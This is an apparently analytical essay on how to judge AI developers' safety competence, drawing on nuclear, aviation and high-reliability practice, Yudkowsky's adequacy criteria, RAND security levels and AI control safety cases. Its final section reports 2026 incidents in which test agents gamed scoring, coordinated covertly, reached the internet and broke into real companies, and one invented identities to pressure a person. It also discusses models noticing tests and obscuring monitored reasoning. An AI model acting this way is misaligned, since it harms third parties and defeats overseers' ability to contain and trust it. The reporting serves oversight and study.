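The redundancy Robinson has in mind is part of what nuclear engineers call defence in depth. They put several barriers between a fault and a disaster, and assume that each barrier will sometimes fail. The International Atomic Energy Agency describes five levels. Sound design and construction should prevent faults, and instruments and automatic controls should catch the faults that occur anyway. Emergency systems such as back-up cooling should keep a fault from melting the core. If the core melts, the containment building and the accident procedures should hold the radioactivity in. If radioactivity escapes, the authorities evacuate people who live nearby.

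A developer can build layers of this kind against users who want help making a pathogen. It can train the model to refuse, run a separate program that screens requests and answers, and have staff investigate suspicious accounts. Outside the company, firms that sell synthetic DNA can check their orders. If each of the four layers misses one attempt in ten, and the misses are independent, one attempt in 10,000 gets through. But if one attempt in a hundred comes from someone who knows how to beat all four, slightly more than one in a hundred gets through. At Fukushima, the same tsunami flooded the back-up generators and much of the equipment that distributed their power. A developer that uses one copy of a model to watch another should expect the two to share some blind spots.

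Near-miss reporting helps an industry find hazards before they cause accidents. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way of warning TWA's. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report such events to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA's analysts read each report, call the sender if something is unclear, remove the names, alert the people who can fix the problem and put the account in a public database. A person who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

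A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain extended the method to offshore oil after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator goes through roughly these steps:

1. It describes the system, its use and the conditions in which it will run.
2. It states the main claim, for example that the yearly risk to any worker is below a certain figure.
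3. It lists the hazards and breaks the main claim into smaller ones, such as "a gas leak will not reach the living quarters".
4. It attaches evidence to each small claim, such as calculations, test results or operating records.
5. It writes down its assumptions and looks for ways in which the argument could be wrong.
6. Independent reviewers attack the argument, and the regulator accepts or rejects it.
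7. The operator revises the case whenever the system or its use changes.

The method reverses the burden of proof. A software company may normally sell a product unless someone shows it is dangerous, while an offshore operator may not start until it has argued convincingly that its platform is safe. A bad safety case can be worse than none, because it reassures people. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that its writers had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe.

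### Organisations that seldom fail

Procedures work only if people follow them even when they are tired, hurried or outranked. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley looked for organisations that managed this. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes aircraft carriers, whose crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded, moving deck and rarely have a disaster. Carriers seemed to be an exception to the prevailing view that most organisations doing complex and dangerous work under time pressure will at some point fail spectacularly.

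Rochlin and colleagues wrote that the work was so complex that nobody on or off the ship could know every task needed to keep the aircraft flying safely. They were surprised at how flexible the crew was, since a carrier's steep hierarchy and strong means of enforcing it had led them to expect formal orders and strict obedience. Even the most junior sailor on deck had the authority, and the duty, to stop flight operations on seeing a danger. In a story often repeated in this field, a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship's airborne planes went to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day the seaman's superiors commended him in a formal ceremony.

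Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later drew five principles from such research, which MRO's *Five Principles of High Reliability Organizations* (2022) summarises. Reliable organisations are preoccupied with failure, and after a near miss they ask whether they were good or lucky. They are reluctant to simplify, so they look for root causes. They pay attention to operations and control changes carefully. They are committed to resilience, so they keep spending on training and repairs. They defer to expertise, so the person who knows most about a problem decides, whatever their rank. AHRQ, the American government's healthcare-research agency, recommends the same principles and stresses that safety is never finished, because new threats keep appearing.

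Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) is the classic argument that good habits are not enough. Perrow, a sociologist, studied Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stuck open while a light in the control room suggested it had closed. The operators thought the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. Perrow called such accidents normal because he thought they were inevitable wherever a system's parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and trouble spreads too fast for anyone to step in. Safety devices can make matters worse, because they add parts that interact. He thought society should abandon nuclear power.

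In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two schools on the American nuclear arsenal, whose record appeared excellent. He found a string of close calls. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airbase in Duluth mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots of nuclear-armed fighters prepared to take off until an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Sagan also found that organisations learned little from such events, because the people involved had reasons to hide them or describe them as successes. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never promised freedom from accidents and had studied organisations that failed far less often than expected.

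Later work on reliability supports part of the criticism. *Organizing for Reliability*, a collection that Roberts co-edited, notes that the units in the original research belonged to larger organisations and did not necessarily represent them. An organisation can also lose its reliability quickly. In 2001 the submarine *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese fishing-training ship and killed nine people, after crew members did not question their captain, though their jobs required it. APSF (2003), the newsletter of an American foundation for patient safety in anaesthesia, says the submarine's culture of reliability disappeared within hours.

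Roberts suggested identifying reliable organisations by how often they could have failed catastrophically but didn't. An organisation qualifies if the answer is tens of thousands of times, as it is for an aircraft carrier's landings. No frontier developer has done anything comparable that often, so assessors can look for the habits of reliable organisations but can't yet check them against a record. Perrow's two conditions also fit AI agents well, because agents act quickly and behave in ways their developers did not foresee.

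### What a general AI is supposed to do

Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who called high-reliability engineering "the bare minimum", wrote *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* partly in reply to remarks Joshua Achiam made while at OpenAI. In 2021, Achiam wrote that rejecting other fields' safety practices wholesale was among the dumbest mistakes that otherwise smart people had ever made. The following year, he called for hundreds of pages of specifications setting out, for each area of use, how an AI should behave and how much error was acceptable.

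Byrnes's former colleagues built parts for missiles and for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each part had to do, such as measure a quantity every few milliseconds within a set noise limit, and what heat, vibration and radiation it would face. They used this knowledge to build models that predicted the part's performance. They then ran tests to collect measurements that might contradict the models, because they would have learned little from a pass alone. The probe's sensor worked on its first trip into the sun's outer atmosphere, even though nobody could rehearse the trip.

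Suppose a company wants an AI to build a huge business from nothing, as Jeff Bezos did. Byrnes points out that nobody could have written a specification for Bezos in 1994, because the modern cloud-computing business did not exist until he and his staff invented it. An AI like this would be valuable because nobody could tell it in advance what to do. A long list of prohibitions doesn't solve this problem. If the AI obeys only the letter of the list, it will find loopholes, and if it can be relied on to obey the spirit, the single rule "don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages of prohibitions.

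One commenter on the post observed that developers already write very long specifications for chatbots, on topics from medical advice to bioweapons, and that people who distrust abstract arguments will expect this to keep working. Another proposed narrower targets, such as a 99.99% success rate at resisting certain kinds of attack in a single use of the model. Byrnes compared this to testing a car at low speed on a warm, dry, indoor track. A car that is very reliable there may still crash in cold rain. He wrote that language models can be reliable in familiar situations but aren't robust in strange ones, and that nobody had made one that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules.

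Byrnes seems right that we can learn little from a narrow target about an AI that runs a company for years. The commenter is right about products that do narrow jobs, including many of those on sale. Even so, a model that resists 99.99% of attacks will fail against a thousand out of ten million. Another commenter, who had worked on large computer systems, warned that beyond about 99.9%, each further step requires spending far more money and giving up far more features and speed than the last. Companies in a race will be reluctant to do that.

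A more promising reply draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Leveson argues that many accidents happen even though every part worked as designed. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of the unfolding legs as a landing and switched off the engines. In her method, engineers first name the losses they want to avoid. They then describe the system states in which such a loss could happen, map who or what controls the system, and identify which commands would lead to those states if given wrongly, at the wrong time, or not at all. Finally, they add constraints that keep the system out of those states. The commenter who cited Leveson gave the example of a device that lightning must never hit. Its designers can't control lightning, so they treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state to prevent.

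This method doesn't require developers to predict everything an AI will do. A developer can decide that an agent with hacking skills, internet access and no human watching is an unsafe state, whatever the agent intends, and build its test systems so that the three never occur together. But an AI that runs a business needs the internet, money and freedom from constant supervision, so the developer must either forbid that valuable use or rely on the AI's motives. Byrnes suspects that any workable specification will have to describe motivation or disposition, and says he doesn't know how to write one.

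### Safety cases for AI

Several groups have tried to write safety cases for AI despite this gap. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it could do harm but can be trusted not to, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. Developers have mostly relied on the first argument, which is the easiest to test but stops holding as their models improve.

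In *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case*, Korbak and colleagues (2025) made an argument of the second kind for a hypothetical agent that a company uses internally and that might try to smuggle out sensitive data. A red team, playing the attacker, builds versions of the model that try as hard as possible to steal data in a simulated workplace, and the company measures how often its safeguards stop them. The company must then defend three further claims: that the red team drew out the model's full ability, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use, and that the company was cautious in estimating the probability of theft from the test results.

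This is recognisably the method used for oil platforms, and it helps a reviewer see which claims to challenge. The second claim looks the weakest. Robinson warned in The Atlantic that models are getting better at noticing when someone is testing them and might behave differently afterwards. Physical components such as steel beams don't do this, and nuclear engineering offers no remedy for it. The red team's approach avoids part of the problem because the attacking model is trying to win, so good behaviour under observation can't make the result look better than it is. The approach still depends on humans, or weaker AI systems, finding the attacks that a stronger model would find.

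### Which practices carry over

| Practice | Can a developer adopt it now? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee can halt a dangerous test | Yes | Pressure to launch |
| Protected reporting of near misses, shared between companies | Yes | Fear of lawsuits and of helping rivals |
| Written approval before anyone changes a test environment | Yes | Slower research |
| Several independent layers of safeguards | Largely | AI monitors may share the model's blind spots |
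| Safety case for a limited use | Largely | Tests may miss some abilities |
| Safety case for a model that could cause a catastrophe | Needs new science | Nobody can yet verify the model's motives |
| Numerical limit on the yearly risk of catastrophe | Needs new science | No failure rates to calculate from |
| Full specification of correct behaviour | Needs new science | The most valuable tasks are the ones nobody can describe in advance |
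| Decades of experience with one design | Does not fit | Developers replace models within months |
| Evacuation zones | Does not fit | Software can be copied anywhere |

The practices that developers can adopt now require money, patience and managers who will accept a delay. Robinson's complaint is mostly about these practices, and he is right that other people know how to carry them out. A developer that lacks them can't justify this by pointing to unsolved scientific problems. Assessors can check for them today, as some published scorecards partly do.

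Copying only the paperwork would be a mistake. Britain's Chancellor has told the nuclear industry and its regulators to deal with excessive risk aversion, "proceduralism" and a reluctance to challenge established ways of working, according to nuclear-news' *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call* (2026). The industry's chief executives agreed that they needed reform and warned that without it the country could run short of secure energy. Too much caution also harms people, though those harmed are harder to count. The reluctance to challenge routines would also worry Weick and Sutcliffe, because people who don't question them tend to miss new dangers.

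If meeting a requirement would take new science, the assessor should record it as unmet rather than drop it because every developer fails. Nuclear regulators don't waive the requirement for a containment building because an operator can't work out how to build one. A developer can still narrow what it has to prove, for instance by keeping a model off the internet or selling it only for tasks on which the model has been thoroughly tested.

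Asking what a practice was for helps when the practice itself doesn't fit AI. Planners draw evacuation zones because radiation weakens with distance and people can move away from it. The nearest equivalent for AI is the ability to switch off every running copy of a model quickly. A developer has that ability only while it holds all the copies, so it loses it if it publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them.

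## Judging developers by the competence alignment would require

When President Kennedy committed the United States to a moon landing in May 1961, no American had yet orbited the Earth. NASA had no organisation to copy, so its engineers worked out what the journey would require. A crew would have to live in space for up to two weeks, and two spacecraft would have to meet and dock in orbit. NASA flew the Gemini missions to learn how to do both.

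Under the alignment-competence standard, an assessor also starts from the task, working out what it would require of an organisation and comparing a developer with those requirements, whether or not any existing organisation meets them. The assessor can't get the full list of requirements from existing industries, partly because, as Byrnes argued, nobody can specify in advance what a general AI should do. The list has to come from a theory of how the task could go wrong, and people disagree about that theory.

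### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

Yudkowsky wrote his list in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what minimal, adequate and good AGI projects would look like. Yudkowsky mostly sees projects as either adequate or not, but he gave the researcher a scale. The list stayed private until 2022 because his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) kept trying to write a better version and never liked the result.

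| Dimension | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody in power opposes the very idea of aligning AI | A contract gives control of the AI to the group that understands alignment, not to the board | The whole board understands the danger, and accepts that technical leaders may be ready to erase the AI if the board tries to release it |
| Secrecy of research | Staff may keep a discovery to themselves, at some personal cost | A closed group guards dangerous ideas with the leaders' approval | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and only people who need a piece of information get it |
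| Security | Strangers can't wander through the building | "Your little brother" can't steal the AI | Major governments can't steal it unnoticed without unusual effort |
| Common good | Leaders don't openly praise dictatorship | Leaders explicitly want a good future for everyone, and would release a cancer cure if they had one | Leaders commit themselves to what humanity would want on reflection, and put avoiding harm to humanity ahead of their own bright ideas |
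| Understanding of alignment | Some leaders vaguely grasp that an AI won't automatically do what the boss wants | The safety team's work is neither obvious nor wrong | Someone able to invent deep new safety measures leads the technical work, with almost unlimited backing |
| Resources | Enough money, talent and computing power to attract more | A year ahead of the field on a goal the project chooses | Two years ahead of everyone |

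He added an "excellent" level for command, security and resources, but warned each time that trying to reach it could make things worse. Military-grade security, for example, would probably bring in a government that he did not trust to command the project.

The demands for secrecy, security and a long lead all exist because Yudkowsky expects a year or more of danger. During that time the leading project can't yet align its system well enough for the one job he thinks it must do, which is to stop the next project from destroying the world. A thief could strip out the safety measures and run a copy at full power. He guessed that a rival who learned only the main ideas could build an unsafe version with a tenth of the labour. The demand for good intentions exists because whoever controlled the first such system would have a veto over later uses of the technology, and so over much of humanity's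 future.

A project needs to be adequate on all six. If it had an independent 80% chance on each, it would have a 26% chance of being adequate on all of them (0.8^6). An assessor who averages the six grades will therefore overrate a company with five good grades and inadequate security.

Yudkowsky thought understanding of alignment was the hardest dimension to achieve, and it is also the hardest to check. He argued that people with ordinary caution can't recognise the deeper kind. He wrote that a new project would, in practice, have to trust either him or his colleague Nate Soares on this, although he would not rule out one with Paul Christiano in technical command. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that is not technical command. A regulator can't use a test that only its author can mark. But part of the "adequate" level is easier to use. It says the project must write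 down the assumptions its safety depends on, in plain factual terms, and keep checking that they are still true, much as a good safety case does.

In 2017 Yudkowsky thought that DeepMind might begin to have a chance if it changed a great deal, and that OpenAI was further behind. Five years later his colleague Rob Bensinger commented on Yudkowsky's document that no existing project was anywhere near adequate on all six requirements. These verdicts are too old to apply to today's companies. The requirements are less dated, though some conflict with how developers now make money. For example, Yudkowsky wanted the AI kept in a room with no internet connection, which a company can't do with its main product if it sells access to millions of customers.

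### Whether the staff would stop

Many developers hope that each generation of AI, while people can still control it, will help researchers align a slightly more capable successor. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes a plan of this kind, in which OpenAI would build an automated AI researcher and work with it on the alignment problem. OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards having one by March 2028, according to Fortune (2026).

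In 2023 Raymond Arnold, who helps to run the web forum LessWrong, considered what such plans would require of the organisation carrying them out, leaving aside whether the science could work. Before every step, someone must decide whether the next system is safe to run, and stopping indefinitely must be a real option. Arnold thought that a company without that option was in effect planning a catastrophe.

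Stopping a project is hard because the warning signs may be subtle, and the people best placed to see them would have to give up a plan they have worked on for years. A manager who halts a project leaves a team with nothing to do, and its members may worry about their jobs or go back to improving the model. Engineers who have had to follow pointless security procedures learn to get around the useful ones too. A researcher who thinks the halt is silly can resign and continue the work at a competitor.

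Arnold concluded that this kind of reliability had to be among a company's top three priorities. The people he talked to at AI companies seemed to have it in their top seven. He admitted that the numbers came from his own experience of trying to change how groups behave. He also had little evidence on how long such a change takes. One group of hospitals in Iowa reported a large fall in serious safety events over eight years, but its report didn't clearly define the measure. Still, hospitals find out quickly when they have harmed someone, and AI developers may not, so it would be surprising if developers could change much faster.

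One reader replied that companies develop such cultures only when regulators force them to. Another thought that chip designers and makers of self-driving cars were a better model than hospitals, because those companies pay large teams to find faults before an expensive launch. Both replies are compatible with Arnold's main point that a written promise to pause is weak evidence that a company could pause. OpenAI's decision to shelve a launch after failed safety tests is better evidence, but a company that delays a product can keep training the model and using it internally, which the kind of halt Arnold describes would also stop.

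### Security, level by level

Outsiders can measure security better than the other dimensions because the research organisation RAND (2024) has published a scale for it. After interviewing about thirty experts, RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessed passwords and bribed employees to an armed break-in. They defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker each should stop.

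| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, bug bounties |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorists, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Very limited access to weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
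| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, eight independent layers |

Yudkowsky's "adequate" security corresponds roughly to SL4, since he wanted to defeat everything short of an unusual effort by a major government. In 2024 RAND's researchers judged SL5 impossible at the time and thought developers would probably need help from national-security agencies to reach it. The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the last two. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether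 a company must limit access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

Even a high security level leaves some risk, because an attacker can try again. If leading state hackers mounted ten operations against a company in a year, each with an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%.

Developers mostly describe their security in looser terms. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's framework recommended protection generally in line with SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the model's abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) noted that the framework did not list the measures because the company expected them to change substantially. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reported that Anthropic's standard for its more dangerous models covered criminals and insiders, but covered state programmes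 only if they did not single the company out. That puts the standard's aim near SL3.

Outside estimates are similar. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that perhaps a few were starting on SL4, but she warned that nobody states this publicly. A more recent essay from spring 2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier companies broadly at SL3, with a few measures from SL4. Anthropic, for instance, lets only approved programs run on certain machines and limits how fast data can leave its network. RAND's researchers wanted that limit enforced in the hardware, but Anthropic enforces it in the network.

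Even an SL3 rating may overstate the developers' security. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day its limited release began. A few weeks earlier Anthropic had accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. Neither incident involved stolen weights, so neither proves that the weights were poorly guarded. But SL3 is supposed to cover insiders and suppliers, so it should stop an intruder who gets in through a contractor.

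The security a company needs to meet a given level also rises over time, because RAND's researchers defined the levels by what attackers can do, and AI is making attackers more capable. If a criminal gang can rent a model that finds software flaws as well as a good intelligence agency does, the measures that used to meet SL3 may no longer stop the gang. AI used inside a company adds a threat that the researchers did not have in mind in 2024, because the model might try to copy itself out.

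*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that a careful company should not go straight to SL5. It considers SL3 about right for the models of the time, because SL3 would keep criminals from stealing weights and spreading them. It holds that real assurance would take SL5, but that a company adopting SL5 alone would slow down while less careful rivals hurried on. That may be sound strategy, but it means accepting that the company would be running models without assurance that they are secure.

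RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* now provides a separate scale for research secrecy. It identifies 44 ways the ideas behind a model could leak and proposes five levels of protection, matched to the same five classes of attacker. Ideas are harder to guard than weights. Stealing a frontier model's weights requires copying a huge file, while an idea can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. An employee who joins a rival can also take ideas along, as another reader pointed out below Yudkowsky's document.

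### How hard alignment is

How much competence a developer needs depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. Anthropic set out optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases in its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* and said it did not know which was true. In its pessimistic case, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Yudkowsky thinks the problem has a solution, but that developers are very unlikely to find it in time.

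| If alignment is | Then | People who lean this way | A developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Present methods, or modest improvements, keep working, and faults show up early and small | Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope | Good engineering, testing and repair, plus security against thieves |
| Intermediate | Present methods will fail at some point, but careful people can see it coming and find better ones | Pachocki | Monitoring that still works, a research programme that keeps pace, and the ability to halt |
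| Very hard | Methods that pass every test on weaker systems fail on a stronger one, and there is no second try | Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI | All six dimensions at "adequate", or the restraint not to build |

Belrose and Pope argued in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control* that developers have advantages over an AI that no parent or employer has over a person. They can read and change every number in the network, run it as often as they like in invented situations, and use training to adjust whatever produces bad behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar practical conclusion for a different reason. They expect businesses to keep unreliable systems away from important decisions. Even if these optimists are right, a developer still needs strong security, because someone who steals a well-behaved model can retrain it to behave badly.

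Pachocki finds the problem harder than that because, as models improve, they work in situations less and less like those in training, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of how the values they learned will carry over. Developers mainly use two methods. They reward good behaviour during training, which works well on average but depends on having covered the right situations. They also train models on writing that shows a well-meaning AI, but further training on very hard goals can undo this, because the model may learn to distort its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

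OpenAI therefore relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish anything in that text, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions. Pachocki reports that the method is getting less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

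He also writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but weaker monitoring makes it harder for the developer to check whether the improvement is real. The evidence counts somewhat against the easy case. It can't distinguish the intermediate case from the very hard one, because they differ over what happens with systems that could defeat their developers, and no such systems exist yet.

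In its 2017 strategy, which Bensinger quoted in the discussion of Yudkowsky's document, MIRI went further than the six dimensions. It held that developers should be able to give a reasonable account of what all the high-level computation in their system is doing, much as a security engineer can explain why a program has no unforeseen holes. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, compares his field to neuroscience. Researchers can discover small mechanisms inside a model, he writes, but its overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". If MIRI's requirement is right, OpenAI fails it by Pachocki's description, and so does everyone else who trains models this way. Someone who leans towards the intermediate case would answer that people fly safely in aircraft whose turbulence nobody can calculate exactly. But a model, unlike air, can detect when someone is testing it.

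### What insiders say about readiness

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board on their readiness for AGI until October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that the world was not ready either.

People often quote that line without its context. Brundage did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute it. He distinguished being ready now from being on track to be ready in time, which he thought depended on safety culture, regulation and how hard safety turned out to be. By readiness he meant the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable systems safely, securely and beneficially, which is broader than alignment. He still advised most people who had the chance to work at OpenAI to take it. His statement is now two years old and describes companies whose models were much weaker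 than today's.

In September 2026, while still in charge of OpenAI's research, Pachocki wrote that he believes "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share minimum safety standards, and he wants governments to make such standards compulsory.

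Pachocki's claim is about speed, and he does not say that alignment is impossible or that OpenAI should stop now. In the same essay, he explains that OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he does not think researchers should collectively accelerate the field greatly. A company can hardly meet the alignment-competence standard when its chief scientist doubts that anyone can safely keep up the pace.

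These statements deserve some weight because both men had seen more of OpenAI than any outside assessor, and saying that the company isn't ready is not obviously good for business. But talk of dangerous power can also impress investors, and neither man knew rival companies as well as his own. Their statements support a verdict of "not yet", but they don't show how far there is to go.

### Objections, and what an assessor can observe

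Critics can fairly object that nobody knows how to measure the competence this standard requires. Yudkowsky partly agrees, since he thinks most people can't recognise the understanding he has in mind. There is no exam for aligning a superhuman AI, and no developer has done it. But assessors can still test parts of the task, as NASA did in the Gemini programme.

One part of this competence is predicting what training will produce. Before a large training run, a developer could write down what it expects the model to be able to do, how it expects the model to behave in tests it was never trained on, and how confident it is. An outsider would choose some of the questions, so that the developer couldn't stick to easy ones, then hold the predictions and check them after training. A good baseline is the prediction that the new model will behave just like the last one. A developer that can't beat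 that baseline doesn't understand its own training very well. Pachocki says that OpenAI works hard on testable predictions and that large training runs still sometimes surprise it. Publishing both correct and incorrect predictions would let outsiders see how often this happens and whether it is becoming rarer.

An unannounced drill would test Arnold's worry. The person responsible would receive realistic evidence that a model is dangerous and order a halt. An observer would record how long it took to pause every running copy, whether anyone had to ask who was in charge, whether managers tried to overrule the order, and whether the researchers had other work to go to. A real halt that cost the company money would be more convincing than any drill.

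A company's ability to keep secrets can also be tested. A reader of Yudkowsky's document suggested offering an employee a bonus for getting confidential information out of another team. The best result is that the other team reports the suspicious questions. It is less reassuring if the employee just fails to get the information. If the employee succeeds, the company has found a weakness without suffering a real leak. For the security of model weights, an assessor can ask which of RAND's categories of attacker the company claims to stop, and who has tried to break in to test that claim.

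Such tests are much better at revealing incompetence than at proving competence. To be 95% sure that a developer's predictions fail less than once in a hundred times, an outsider would need to see 299 independent predictions all come true. Even that record would cover only models too weak to take over, and if Yudkowsky is right, stronger models will differ from them in the way that matters. So a company that fails these tests has failed the standard, but for one that passes, the entry should be "not shown".

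A second complaint is that every developer fails this standard, which makes it useless for choosing between them. That is true, and someone awarding a contract should use another comparison. But people also need to decide whether anyone should build a given system at all, and ranking developers can't answer that, because even the best one may not be competent enough.

The complaint also leaves out how much companies differ below the pass mark. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic first overall and Mistral last, although the institute's 2025 editions gave no company better than a D for existential safety. Whether these differences matter depends again on how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky pictures the chance of success as an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the bottom and steep in the middle. On a standard S-curve, one step of improvement near the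 bottom might raise the chance from 0.2% to 0.7%, while an equal step in the middle raises it from 27% to 50%. He put both companies he discussed at the bottom for their understanding of alignment, so he had little interest in which was ahead. Someone who thinks alignment is moderately hard would put today's developers further up the curve and care a good deal about which is ahead.

The strongest objection is that the standard assumes a disputed view of the risk. Several of Yudkowsky's requirements make sense only in his scenario, and some would do harm outside it. If alignment is fairly easy, strict secrecy mainly keeps outside researchers from finding faults, and a two-year lead gives one company a great deal of power for no good reason. An assessor should therefore say how hard alignment would have to be for each requirement to make sense. "Fails if alignment is very hard" is a clumsier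 verdict than "fails", but it lets a reader who rejects the premise see which criticisms still apply.

The requirements common to all three cases are still considerable. A developer needs to keep criminals away from its weights, and it should be able to predict roughly what its training will produce and to stop when the prediction goes wrong. Sceptics about takeover have no reason to object, because these requirements would also help against misuse and ordinary accidents. A developer has even less room to object if its own chief scientist says that alignment and monitoring remain unsolved, because it has then accepted at least the intermediate case. Assessors can hold it to the competence that case requires.

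## The 2026 test break-ins judged by all three standards

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the computer systems of real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Developers run these tests to learn how dangerous a model is before they release it. They usually switch off the safeguards in customers' versions, which would hide what the model can do. In the most common kind of test, called capture the flag, a model has to break into a made-up target and retrieve a hidden piece of text.

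### What happened

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems during a test. Anthropic finds out in August |
| April | The first of the break-ins by later Claude models |
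| May | Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI. The staff on call advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
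| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI notices strange activity, connects it to Hugging Face, tells the company and then the public |
| 23–30 July | Anthropic halts its hacking tests, searches old ones, finds three incidents and publishes them |
| 4–5 August | OpenAI and the British government disclose further incidents, and then Meta discloses one |
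| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and outside investigators publish theirs |
| September | Anthropic adds the January incident and takes a harsher view of the other three |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents after The Wall Street Journal reports them |

The Hugging Face case began with agents cheating on an OpenAI test. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, and then a way onto the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, all of which should have been working alone. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was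 scored. They ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and took some private data. Most of them already had the answers, and OpenAI's scoring program would have accepted those answers, so the attack did not help them.

On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already stopped the intruders. This was the first contact between the two companies about OpenAI's part in the attack, and they realised they were investigating the same event.

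Most of the other break-ins happened in tests built by Irregular, a security-testing company that has worked for all four developers. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports Irregular's explanation that its made-up company shared a name with a real internet address and that some of the tests had internet access by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company of the same name in four runs and reached several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed. An unreleased Anthropic model broke into an unrelated company and stopped when it concluded that the company was real. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an August post that its models had broken into a real website in one of Irregular's tests.

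Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. It identified 19 events that went beyond what it had authorised, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that in one case an agent invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. AISI noticed the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour.

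### As ordinary technology companies

A business customer would ask how the fault arose, how soon the victims heard about it and whether the company fixed it. *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar's post for the security company Sophos, takes a similar approach to the cases. It treats the Hugging Face attack as mostly a failure of containment and argues that the security basics of the past thirty years still decide such cases.

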